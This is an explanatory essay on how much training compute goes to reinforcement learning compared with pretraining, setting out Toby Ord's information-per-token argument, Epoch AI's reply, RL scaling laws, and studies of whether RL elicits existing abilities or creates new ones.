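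On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP of total training compute, many of them considerably less, and that these included models that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that McCandlish then clarified that the figure includes post-training and RL. Some models may have exceeded it, and Vladimir Nesov suggests in a reply that Anthropic's largest did. The figure limits how much RL compute most of these models can have used, but it doesn't show RL's share of the total, which could be 10% or 90%.

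### Why FLOP, hours and cost give different shares

Chips do far fewer useful operations per hour in RL than in pretraining. During pretraining, a chip can process all the tokens of a document at once because the text already exists. In RL, the model has to write its attempts one token at a time, and the chip spends much of each step moving parameters out of memory. Some chips also sit idle while a slow episode finishes.

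Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into money with this formula:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining and 5% to 20% for RL, though in their appendix they use 1% to 10% for RL. If utilisation is 30% for pretraining and 10% for RL, a FLOP of RL costs three times as much as a FLOP of pretraining.

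DeepSeek used 147,000 chip-hours to train R1 and R1-Zero and 2.79 million to train V3, so reasoning training took 5% of the hours. If the chips ran at 5% to 20% utilisation, reasoning training used between 2.6 × 10²² and 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP. That is only 0.8% to 3% of the roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to pretrain V3.

Whether RL made up more than half of the training of Reflection AI's Beam could depend on the unit of measurement. Its main RL run took about 63% of the combined chip-time of pretraining and RL. If chips performed a third as many FLOP per hour in RL as in pretraining, RL accounted for only about 36% of the FLOP. Beam would then be a hybrid with prediction as the larger part by FLOP, even though RL was the larger part by chip-time.

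Comparing RL with pretraining by spending can give yet another answer, because RL requires not only AI chips but also running the software that agents work on and building the tasks. Kourabi and Patel report that a copy of a website for agents to practise on costs about $20,000, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. The cost of experiments is harder to divide between RL and pretraining. Denain and Wu estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. A developer could spend most of its research budget on RL even if its final runs were mostly pretraining, or the reverse.

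Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, said in February 2026 that more than half of its training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). Pretraining mostly uses existing text, so RL will make up a larger share of the work at a company that sells new tasks than of the computing done by a chip operator.

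Imitation and RL are also becoming harder to separate. Epoch AI's estimates are for "reasoning training", which can include fine-tuning on worked solutions as well as RL. During the RL run for Composer 2.5, Cursor sometimes inserted a hint where the model had made a mistake, such as a list of the tools it could use. It then trained the model without the hint to imitate the probabilities the model gave with the hint. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, warns that a limit on pretraining could lead developers to move ordinary next-token training into the RL stage, 机器之心 reports.

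### Pretraining improves again

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22, 2026. He argues that most methods in modern AI use an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. The losses were measured on OpenAI's own code, which the models had not trained on. They are in natural logarithms, so a loss of 0.904 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among e^0.904, or about 2.5, equally likely tokens.

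The loss barely changed for years and then fell quickly. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from post-training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and an unreleased model reached 0.732, which is equivalent to choosing among about 2.1 equally likely tokens.

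Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it acknowledges that the test data is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve, and the change in tokenization came well before the sharp fall.

Anthropic's data shows a similar pattern. In response to OpenAI, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports Anthropic's losses, which are on a different scale from OpenAI's. The loss stayed at 0.279 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, while the models' scores on Anthropic's index rose from 130 to 140.5. By April 2026 the loss had fallen to 0.250, and by November an internal model had reached 0.225.

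Loss can fall without more pretraining compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training FLOP, which the company has not published. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the start-up Magic reports an extreme case, a model that predicts unseen text as well as the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro but was trained with about 50 times fewer FLOP.

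More efficient pretraining raises the RL share even if developers do no more RL. If pretraining takes nine units of compute and RL takes one, the RL share is 10%. If pretraining then needs only a tenth as much compute, it takes 0.9 units and the RL share rises to 53%.

Developers may instead spend the savings on larger base models. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush says Cursor found that a lower pretraining loss led to better results after RL. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. In the reply to backslashN, Nesov guesses that Anthropic's run will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, at least 15 times as much as most of the Claude models of 2026 took.

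## How much ability each method gets from its compute

A developer divides its compute among pretraining, RL and inference, and the best split depends on how much ability each one adds. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that RL uses training compute far less efficiently than prediction does. He bases this on how much information reaches the model and how quickly OpenAI's first reasoning models improved. In October 2025 he forecast that the gains RL can make with little compute would soon end.

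### Bits per token

When a model succeeds at a task with probability p, finding out whether one attempt passed or failed gives it this many bits on average:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a success rate of 50%, H is exactly 1 bit, the most that a pass-or-fail reward can carry. At 1%, a success carries 6.6 bits, but 99 attempts out of 100 fail and carry about 0.014 bits each, so the average is 0.08 bits per attempt. The formula gives the same average at 99%. In the essay published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord notes that this could be a problem for practical uses that need reliability above 99%, because a model that nearly always succeeds learns little from each attempt.

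Prediction gives the model something to learn at every token. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Knowing how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits, and knowing the preceding text reduces it to about 3 for most of pretraining. Ord checks the last figure against GPT-4, assuming it had about a trillion parameters and was trained on about ten trillion tokens. If each parameter stores about 30 bits, the model could store about 3 bits per training token.

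The gap between the methods grows with the length of an attempt, because a longer attempt still ends in a single reward:

| Tokens processed | Prediction, at 3 bits per token | One RL attempt, 50% success | One RL attempt, 1% success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 30,000 bits | 1 bit | 0.08 bits |
| 100,000 | 300,000 bits | 1 bit | 0.08 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 bits | 1 bit | 0.08 bits |

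DeepSeek's R1 generated about 12,000 tokens per problem on the AIME mathematics contest, and a version released four months later generated about 23,000. Ord guesses that OpenAI's o3 generated around a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour and a half. At that length, prediction supplies up to three million times as much information per token as reinforcement learning. An agent that learned from month-long projects would get one bit of information for each month of work.

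### Whether a bit measures value

These totals are a poor guide to ability, as Reflection AI's Beam shows. If each of the 100 million or so attempts in its main RL run earned a pass-or-fail reward, the run supplied on the order of 100 million bits, or about 12 megabytes. At 3 bits per token, pretraining supplied around 71 trillion bits, some 700,000 times as many. Yet the last fifth of the RL run alone added six percentage points to Beam's score on DeepSWE. If ability grew in proportion to bits, even the whole run would have had no noticeable effect.

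Each bit of information from RL is more useful because it concerns the task, while many of the bits from prediction do not. A few bits from RL can help a great deal if the model already knows several approaches, since ten bits are enough to pick one approach from 1,024. They help much less if none of the model's approaches is good.

Ord accepts that relevance weakens his argument, but he still thinks a gap of around a million is large enough to have some practical effect.

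Developers can also get more than one bit from an attempt. If the reward is the number of tests a program passes out of 15, it has 16 possible values and can carry up to 4 bits. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from even a very finely graded score.

Written feedback can carry much more information than a reward alone. An error message may identify the faulty line, and a reviewer may explain what to do instead. The hints Cursor used to train Composer 2.5 had a similar effect because they produced a signal at every token of the corrected passage.

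Another method is to train a network to estimate the chance of success at each point in an attempt, as AlphaZero's network does for positions in a game. If the estimate falls from 70% to 20% after a coding agent edits a file, training can discourage that edit and leave the rest of the attempt alone. The network combines the results of many attempts, which helps identify which steps caused a failure. But it adds no new information about the tasks, because it learns from the same final rewards.

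Graded rewards alone do little to close the information gap. If they provided four bits per 10,000-token attempt, prediction would still provide 7,500 times as much information. The better reply to Ord is that the bits differ in usefulness, but nobody has found a way to measure the difference.

Getting less information per token also wouldn't by itself give RL diminishing returns. Suppose RL always supplied a ten-thousandth as much useful information per token as prediction. It would need 10,000 times as much compute to reach a given level of ability, but each further tenfold increase would add as much ability as it does in pretraining. Returns get worse only if the information per token falls during training, which happens when attempts get longer. If their length grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far, total tokens grow with the square of that number, and 100 times the compute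 yields only ten times as many rewards.

### What the o1 charts imply

Ord's other argument relies on measured returns. When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, it published two charts of the model's AIME score, one plotted against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Both use a logarithmic scale for compute, so a straight line means each tenfold increase adds the same number of points. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that many people misread these charts and get too excited about the results.

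In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimates that the charts for inference and RL each cover a hundredfold increase in compute. Over that range, more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is roughly half as steep, so the same improvement takes about twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute.

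The figure depends on the shape of the curve. Extending a straight line through his readings gives about 4,300, and an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100% gives about 11,000. A chart from the launch of o3 is roughly consistent with these figures, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

Ord then estimates how much more RL compute would match the improvement from one GPT model to the next, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each step took about 100 times as much pretraining compute. Earlier research suggests that matching that improvement through inference takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute, or three tenfold increases. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases, so it would take six, or one million times as much compute.

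RL could bring large gains despite these poor returns because developers had started with so little of it. Each row of this table is a tenfold increase in RL compute, with pretraining compute set at 1:

| RL compute | Total training compute | Growth in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 to 10 | 2 to 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 to 100 | 11 to 101 | 9.2 times |

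A chart xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that its Grok 4 had already used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind. He expected that another tenfold increase in RL compute might bring one more jump beyond GPT-5, after which RL would be too expensive to scale much further. Using a million times Grok 4's training compute would require replacing each chip xAI had used with five data centres the size of xAI's, and would take five years of the world's electricity.

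That would leave inference as the main way to turn compute into better results. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, argues that this was already happening. He compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with an earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that he assumed was its base. He first estimated how the reasoning model would score if it wrote no more tokens than the older one, then counted the rest of its improvement as the effect of longer reasoning:

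| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Anthropic's later disclosures fit his assumption about the base model, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have the same pretraining loss. But the split understates RL's contribution, because RL taught the newer model to make good use of 30 times as many tokens, which the older model could not have done. The table does show that most of the improvement depends on extra tokens, which users must pay for each time they run the model.

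### Epoch AI's reply

In February 2026, Epoch AI replied that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, so Ord had to infer the scale, and he estimated the slopes from a few points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one comparison at much smaller scale, a newer RL method improved more than twice as fast with compute as GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1. Epoch added that OpenAI had little reason to make o1's RL efficient, because RL was then a small part of the training cost.

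Ord's million-fold estimate is more sensitive to the slope than to the exchange rate between training and inference. If RL became as efficient as inference, three tenfold increases would match a GPT step instead of six, and the estimate would fall to a thousand. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that cutting training compute tenfold requires about 1.4 tenfold increases in inference compute. With that exchange rate and Ord's slope, the estimate is still about 400,000.

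Epoch agrees with Ord that RL helps largely by letting models make use of longer outputs, but it expects the cost of those outputs to fall quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total price fell about threefold in eight months, which is equivalent to about fivefold a year. Epoch roughly estimates that prices generally fall five- to tenfold a year. At tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

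These savings may be smaller in practice than on tests. Developers make cheap models partly by training them to imitate stronger ones, and Epoch notes that these models tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work. Falling prices for using a given level of ability also don't rebut Ord's claim about training, because his estimate concerns how much RL it takes to reach the next level.

Spending on inference can also rise because models are doing bigger jobs. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes measuring the cost of inference as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same work. Suppose a model does a one-hour job for $5 and a person would charge $100. If its successor does a ten-hour job for $50, the cost is ten times higher but still 5% of the human price. If the successor needs $50 for the one-hour job, the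 fraction has risen to 50%, and a few more improvements of that kind would make the model more expensive than a person. Redwood suspects that progress in 2025 was mostly of the first kind, where models do larger jobs at a similar fraction of the human price.

Some measurements support this. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares 289 software and cybersecurity tasks by the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve them. That number rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take to do the task.

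### A scaling law for RL on language models

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, supplied some of the data that the o1 charts lack. They spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on RL experiments, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model that solved mathematics problems. The success rate on problems they had held out of training followed a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve:

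R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the success rate after RL compute C, R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling the rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

Their best method, ScaleRL, had a ceiling of 0.61 and a B of about 2. With an invented starting rate of 0.21 and an invented midpoint of 4,000 chip-hours, the formula gives:

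| RL compute (chip-hours) | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 29% |
| 4,000 | 41% |
| 8,000 | 53% |
| 16,000 | 59% |
| 32,000 | 60% |

The first two doublings add 12 points each, and the last adds less than two. With this formula, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes 16^(1/B) times as much compute, or only four times as much when B is 2. B would have to be about 0.3 to produce Ord's 10,000-fold figure.

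The two results measure different things. Khatri and colleagues trained one model on one set of problems until it neared its ceiling, whereas OpenAI may have changed its problems and lengthened the model's reasoning along the way. Compared with Ord's line, the sigmoid implies that RL can bring a developer faster gains at first, but that extra compute then becomes almost useless unless something else raises the ceiling.

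Several changes did raise the ceiling. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Allowing the model to write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but led to a higher final score. A larger language model, Llama 4 Scout, overtook the small one with a sixth as much RL compute. Using more compute for pretraining can therefore increase the gains from RL. Researchers would need a joint law for pretraining and RL to predict that effect, because a formula for a single base model cannot capture it.

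Khatri and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run and extrapolating to 100,000. The results closely followed the prediction. Three repeated runs suggested an error of about 0.02 in the ceiling. The fits leave out the first 1,500 chip-hours or so, when the curve is less regular.

The largest of these runs was still small compared with a commercial one. Beam's main RL run took about 7 million chip-hours, 70 times as many as that run, and its agents worked through long software tasks that the experiments didn't include. The held-out problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, so the law is much less useful for predicting whether a model's skill will carry over to other kinds of problem. In runs that used few problems per update, the model kept improving on the held-out problems while its scores on other tests stagnated.

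The return also depends on how a developer spends the compute within a run. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, divide the total number of attempts into three factors:

C = B_p × n × M

Here B_p is the number of problems in each update, n is the number of attempts at each problem, and M is the number of updates. With 32 problems per update, a developer could run 1,024 updates with 8 attempts per problem, or 16 updates with 512 attempts per problem. Both total 262,144 attempts.

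Cheng and colleagues used about 120,000 chip-hours to test, on three base models, how to divide a compute budget between attempts at each problem and updates to the model. With a small budget, few attempts at each problem and many updates worked best. The best number of attempts rose with the budget and then levelled off. In one set of experiments, 512 attempts per problem remained best even when the researchers tried 2,048.

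On hard problems, extra attempts help the model find rare successes. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has an 8% chance of at least one success in 8 attempts and a 99% chance in 512. On easy problems, extra attempts mainly make the model more reliable at what it can already do. The best number of attempts stops rising because the base model and the set of problems are fixed. Khatri and colleagues similarly found that longer training reaches a limit.

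### Ord's forecast a year later

AI progress has not slowed since October 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) calculated that the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, and every 135 days in 2025. He noted that large increases in RL had not produced any very large jumps.

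METR estimated in its later study of Anthropic that the company's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from RL.

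OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did before. Ord had described pretraining as stalled and RL as about to become expensive, and the first part of that description is now out of date. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI fixed problems that had held back its pretraining for two years, then applied the research it had accumulated meanwhile. If so, some of the progress in 2026 shows that prediction still scales, which fits Ord's view of the two methods but contradicts his forecast.

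The claim that RL now takes too much compute to scale further is harder to test, because nobody outside the leading companies has a recent chart of ability against RL compute. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025 because it had only then adopted RL on a large scale, RL was still producing big gains around the time Ord expected the gains that take little compute to end. But Anthropic might have been catching up from a lower starting point, in which case its gains would fit Ord's account of why early RL gains take little compute.

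Ord also predicted that progress would become narrower. Users of GPT-3 and GPT-4 discovered abilities that the developers had not known about, and Ord expected RL to produce fewer such surprises. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest tests, which include more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models are still worse at tasks that require judgment than at coding. The models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

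This pattern fits Ord's prediction, but it doesn't show that scarce information is the cause. RL needs a reward, and nobody has a quick and reliable way to score a new research direction. Models could lag at such work even if RL extracted thousands of bits from every attempt at a programming task. Ord's explanation would have more support if models failed to improve at easily checked subjects that developers had not trained them on.

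### Inference beyond the lengths used in training

If RL mainly teaches models to reason for longer, its value depends on how much longer. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman 2026, published by the research group Forethought) distinguishes models that benefit from extra inference only up to the amount used in training from models that keep improving beyond it. For example, a model trained with RL on attempts of up to 100,000 tokens might stop improving at that length, or it might keep improving up to a million tokens. Tillman calls the ability to improve beyond the amount used in training "compute extrapolation".

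A single very long attempt during training would raise the maximum without teaching the model much. Tillman therefore sets the limit N so that 99% of training compute went to tasks that took N or less. He proposes measuring a ceiling and a slope. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope is the improvement beyond N divided by the improvement the earlier trend predicted. If a model scores 50% at N and 60% at 10N, where the trend predicted 70%, the slope is 0.5.

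Tillman believes that o1 and R1 could not work effectively for longer than they did in training, and that developers began to master training models to do so only in the past year, perhaps only in some domains. AISI's measurements are consistent with that. AISI found that until late 2025, many models soon stopped benefiting from larger token budgets in cybersecurity tests because they lost track of their progress or failed to recover from mistakes. Recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers typically allow. But training attempts may have been longer than testers' limits, and developers don't publish their length, so a model that benefits from 50 million tokens may have trained at that length.

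In AISI's tests, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cybersecurity task that the best models could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to 14, measured by how long a person takes. If the models used the whole budget, they would use 20 times as many tokens for tasks seven times as long, so their cost relative to a person's would nearly triple. This is therefore partly the expensive kind of scaling that Redwood Research describes.

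Compute extrapolation would weaken Ord's information argument where it is strongest, on very long tasks. A developer that wanted a model to work for ten million tokens could train it on attempts of 100,000 tokens. With a single reward at the end of each attempt, this would give 100 times as many rewards per token as training on full-length attempts. RL would then cost less than Ord's calculation suggests, though users would still pay for the ten million tokens.

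Tillman expects models to extrapolate furthest in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where they can detect incremental progress. A model gains little from more time if it cannot detect whether its work is helping. AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget on HealthBench, a healthcare test that gives models little feedback while they work.

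## Whether reinforcement learning depends on what prediction has already taught

The language models in these scaling studies had all learned to predict text before any RL began. Many researchers think RL on language can't work without that training. Some also argue that RL only brings out abilities the base model already has. If so, better prediction would remain the main source of new abilities.

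### Why a random network finds almost no rewards

RL has nothing to reinforce until some attempt earns a reward. Suppose a problem has one correct answer, and a network with random parameters picks each token of its reply from a vocabulary of 50,000, all equally likely:

| Length of the answer | Chance per attempt | Expected successes in 100 million attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 token | 1 in 50,000 | 2,000 |
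| 2 tokens | 1 in 2.5 billion | 0.04 |
| 3 tokens | 1 in 125 trillion | 0.0000008 |
| 5 tokens | 1 in 3 × 10²³ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

Even with 100 million attempts, about as many as in Beam's main RL run, a random network would probably never produce the correct two-token answer. Most answers can be worded in more than one way, which improves the odds, but a proof or a working program is often hundreds of tokens long.

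AlphaZero could start from random parameters because it chose only among legal moves, usually a few dozen, and some of its early games ended in a win. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that there are so many more possible texts that finding rewards from scratch is nearly impossible. The way a task is written down also affects how hard rewards are to find. The chess models that Shen and colleagues trained write each move as four tokens from a vocabulary of 81, so a random network would produce any particular move about once in 43 million attempts.

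These odds rule out starting a network with random weights on hard problems with pass-or-fail rewards. But the network may not have to learn from human text first, because a developer could begin with easier problems or reward partial success.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, show how much partial credit can do. They invented a small programming language based on an old computer game about sorting robots, so that no model could have seen it in pretraining. The language model Qwen3-4B failed all 128 attempts at every problem in one family. RL with a pass-or-fail reward changed nothing. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the fraction of test cases that each program passed. Performance improved for about 100 training steps and then stalled, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test.

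They then switched back to the pass-or-fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then suddenly climbed to nearly 100%. Each step used 768 attempts, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would have produced a success about every 13 steps, which gave RL something to reinforce. Partial credit made up for the missing successes, but it didn't replace pretraining, which had already taught Qwen3-4B to program in other languages.

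RL may need little pretraining. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, saved copies of a one-billion-parameter model as it pretrained and applied RL to each copy. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, about a six-thousandth of what Beam trained on, RL raised the share of grade-school mathematics problems the model solved at the first attempt from about 2% to 18%. Some runs on copies with 4 to 10 billion tokens of pretraining did not improve, depending on the random seed. From 10 billion tokens on, RL alone did as well as the usual fine-tuning followed by RL.

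RL worked less well on harder, competition-style problems. Bansal and colleagues pretrained a model four times as large, which scored higher both before and after RL but gained no more from RL. When they instead added 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the small model's pretraining, RL improved its scores much more. A fifth of the original pretraining data was already mathematics, so a model pretrained on ordinary web pages would probably need more than 4 billion tokens before RL worked at all.

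### Eliciting an ability or creating one

Researchers test whether RL adds abilities with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a base model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, it has a 28% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32) and a 92% chance in 256 (pass@256). If RL then trains the model to solve the problem on the first attempt, the ability was arguably there already and RL only made it reliable. If the base model fails all 256 attempts and the RL-trained model succeeds, RL seems to have added something.

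A model can improve at the first attempt while the range of problems it can solve shrinks. Take two problems, with invented success rates. The base model solves each of them 5% of the time. After RL, the model solves one of them 80% of the time and never solves the other:

| Attempts per problem | Base model, average pass@k | After RL, average pass@k |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 8 | 34% | 50% |
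| 32 | 81% | 50% |
| 256 | 100% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. In one experiment they applied RL to the base model Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on 821 mathematics problems they had kept out of training:

| RL steps | Solved at the first attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
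| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A comparison of six RL algorithms found only small differences between them. Given many attempts at each of the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 and an RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that makes hundreds of attempts will get some right by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had produced at least one valid solution to five of the six problems they could judge clearly. The pattern also held in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

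Yue and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes RL possible but also limits it. Attempts that resemble what the base model would write sometimes succeed, while attempts that stray far from it are usually nonsense, so RL strengthens approaches the base model already uses. By contrast, a model that learned to predict the reasoning of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every value of k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. But a company that already has the strongest model can't use this method, because it has no better model to imitate.

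Bansal and colleagues found instead that pass@32 rose along with pass@1 when they applied RL directly to a base model. Pass@32 fell slightly only when RL came after fine-tuning on worked solutions, and they blame the fine-tuning for the narrowing. Fine-tuning can't fully explain the findings of Yue and colleagues, who also applied RL directly to base models in most of their mathematics experiments. But their base models may have seen many worked solutions in pretraining, which would have had a similar effect. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at 32 attempts, and Yue and colleagues found that base models often catch up only after tens or hundreds.

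A claim that the base model "already can" solve a problem means little without a limit on k, the number of attempts, because even a random network would solve any problem given enough of them. For long tasks, there is almost no difference between eliciting an ability and creating one. Suppose a task has ten steps and a base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It completes the task about six times in a million attempts, so even pass@1024 is below 1%. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model completes the task 35% of the time. Judged by pass@k, the model would seem to have gained a new ability, although RL only made each step more reliable.

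### Combining skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that RL creates new skills by combining old ones. They first taught a language model invented operations on strings of letters. An operation might reverse a string or double every letter, for example. They then used RL to train the model on problems that required two operations in a row. The model learned to combine pairs it had never seen together, and it also solved problems with more than two operations. It could also combine skills in a different task for which it had learned only the separate skills. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these gains.

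Yuan and colleagues think base models catch up with RL-trained models at large k only on tasks the base models already do well, where RL has little to add. Sun and colleagues cite a result that fits this view. ProRL, a method of prolonged RL, extended what a model could do on two-dimensional letter puzzles where its base model had done poorly.

RL may need training problems that combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with RL on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each skill but mostly failed when a problem required two together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also finds that training on separate skills may not be enough, whereas training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins pairs of problems so that the answer to one is needed to solve the next. On chains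 of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% under ordinary RL, and a 30-billion-parameter model reached 78%, compared with 58%.

Researchers disagree about whether RL can teach a model to combine skills if it has never seen an example of combining them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen two-part problems during fine-tuning learned to solve three- to five-part problems through RL, while models that had learned only the separate skills didn't improve at all. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* offers a possible explanation. Its experiments used an artificial language of rewriting rules, so the researchers knew exactly what the model had seen. After RL, the model solved problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts, but only if pretraining had included orderly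 procedures that used the rules. Seeing each rule was not enough. The string model may have learned its operations in a form that was easier to combine.

There is less evidence that RL finds entirely new strategies. The models that Sun and colleagues trained handled harder and recombined versions of their problems, but still did badly on problems that needed an unusual approach. In *OMEGA*, accuracy on such problems stayed near zero in most settings. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a mathematics experiment in which RL mainly made models better at carrying out solutions they could already plan, while weak planning held them back on new problems. These experiments used small models and short training runs by the standards of 2026, so they can't show what models would discover in a run as large as Beam's.

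### The best split in a chess experiment

A developer should use more of its compute for pretraining if RL mostly elicits abilities the model already has, and more for RL if RL creates new ones. Shen and colleagues measured this trade-off with chess models small enough to train many times.

They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to about 52 billion tokens of human games. They then fine-tuned the models and ran RL on puzzles with 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining, using four sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters. One law fits the results:

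R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles the model solves on the first attempt, and C is the compute used for RL. C_ref is a reference value of C, fixed at 10²⁰ FLOP. L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, and T is the number of pretraining tokens. The function f gives the success rate when C equals C_ref, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in C.

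Pretraining helps through both functions. For puzzles of medium difficulty, the fitted curve is f(L) = 0.031 + 130 × e^(−12.85L), so lowering the loss from 0.55 to 0.50 raises the success rate at the reference point from about 14% to 24%. Pretraining on more games also makes RL work faster. Ten times as many tokens adds roughly 1.7 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, and a larger model adds a little more.

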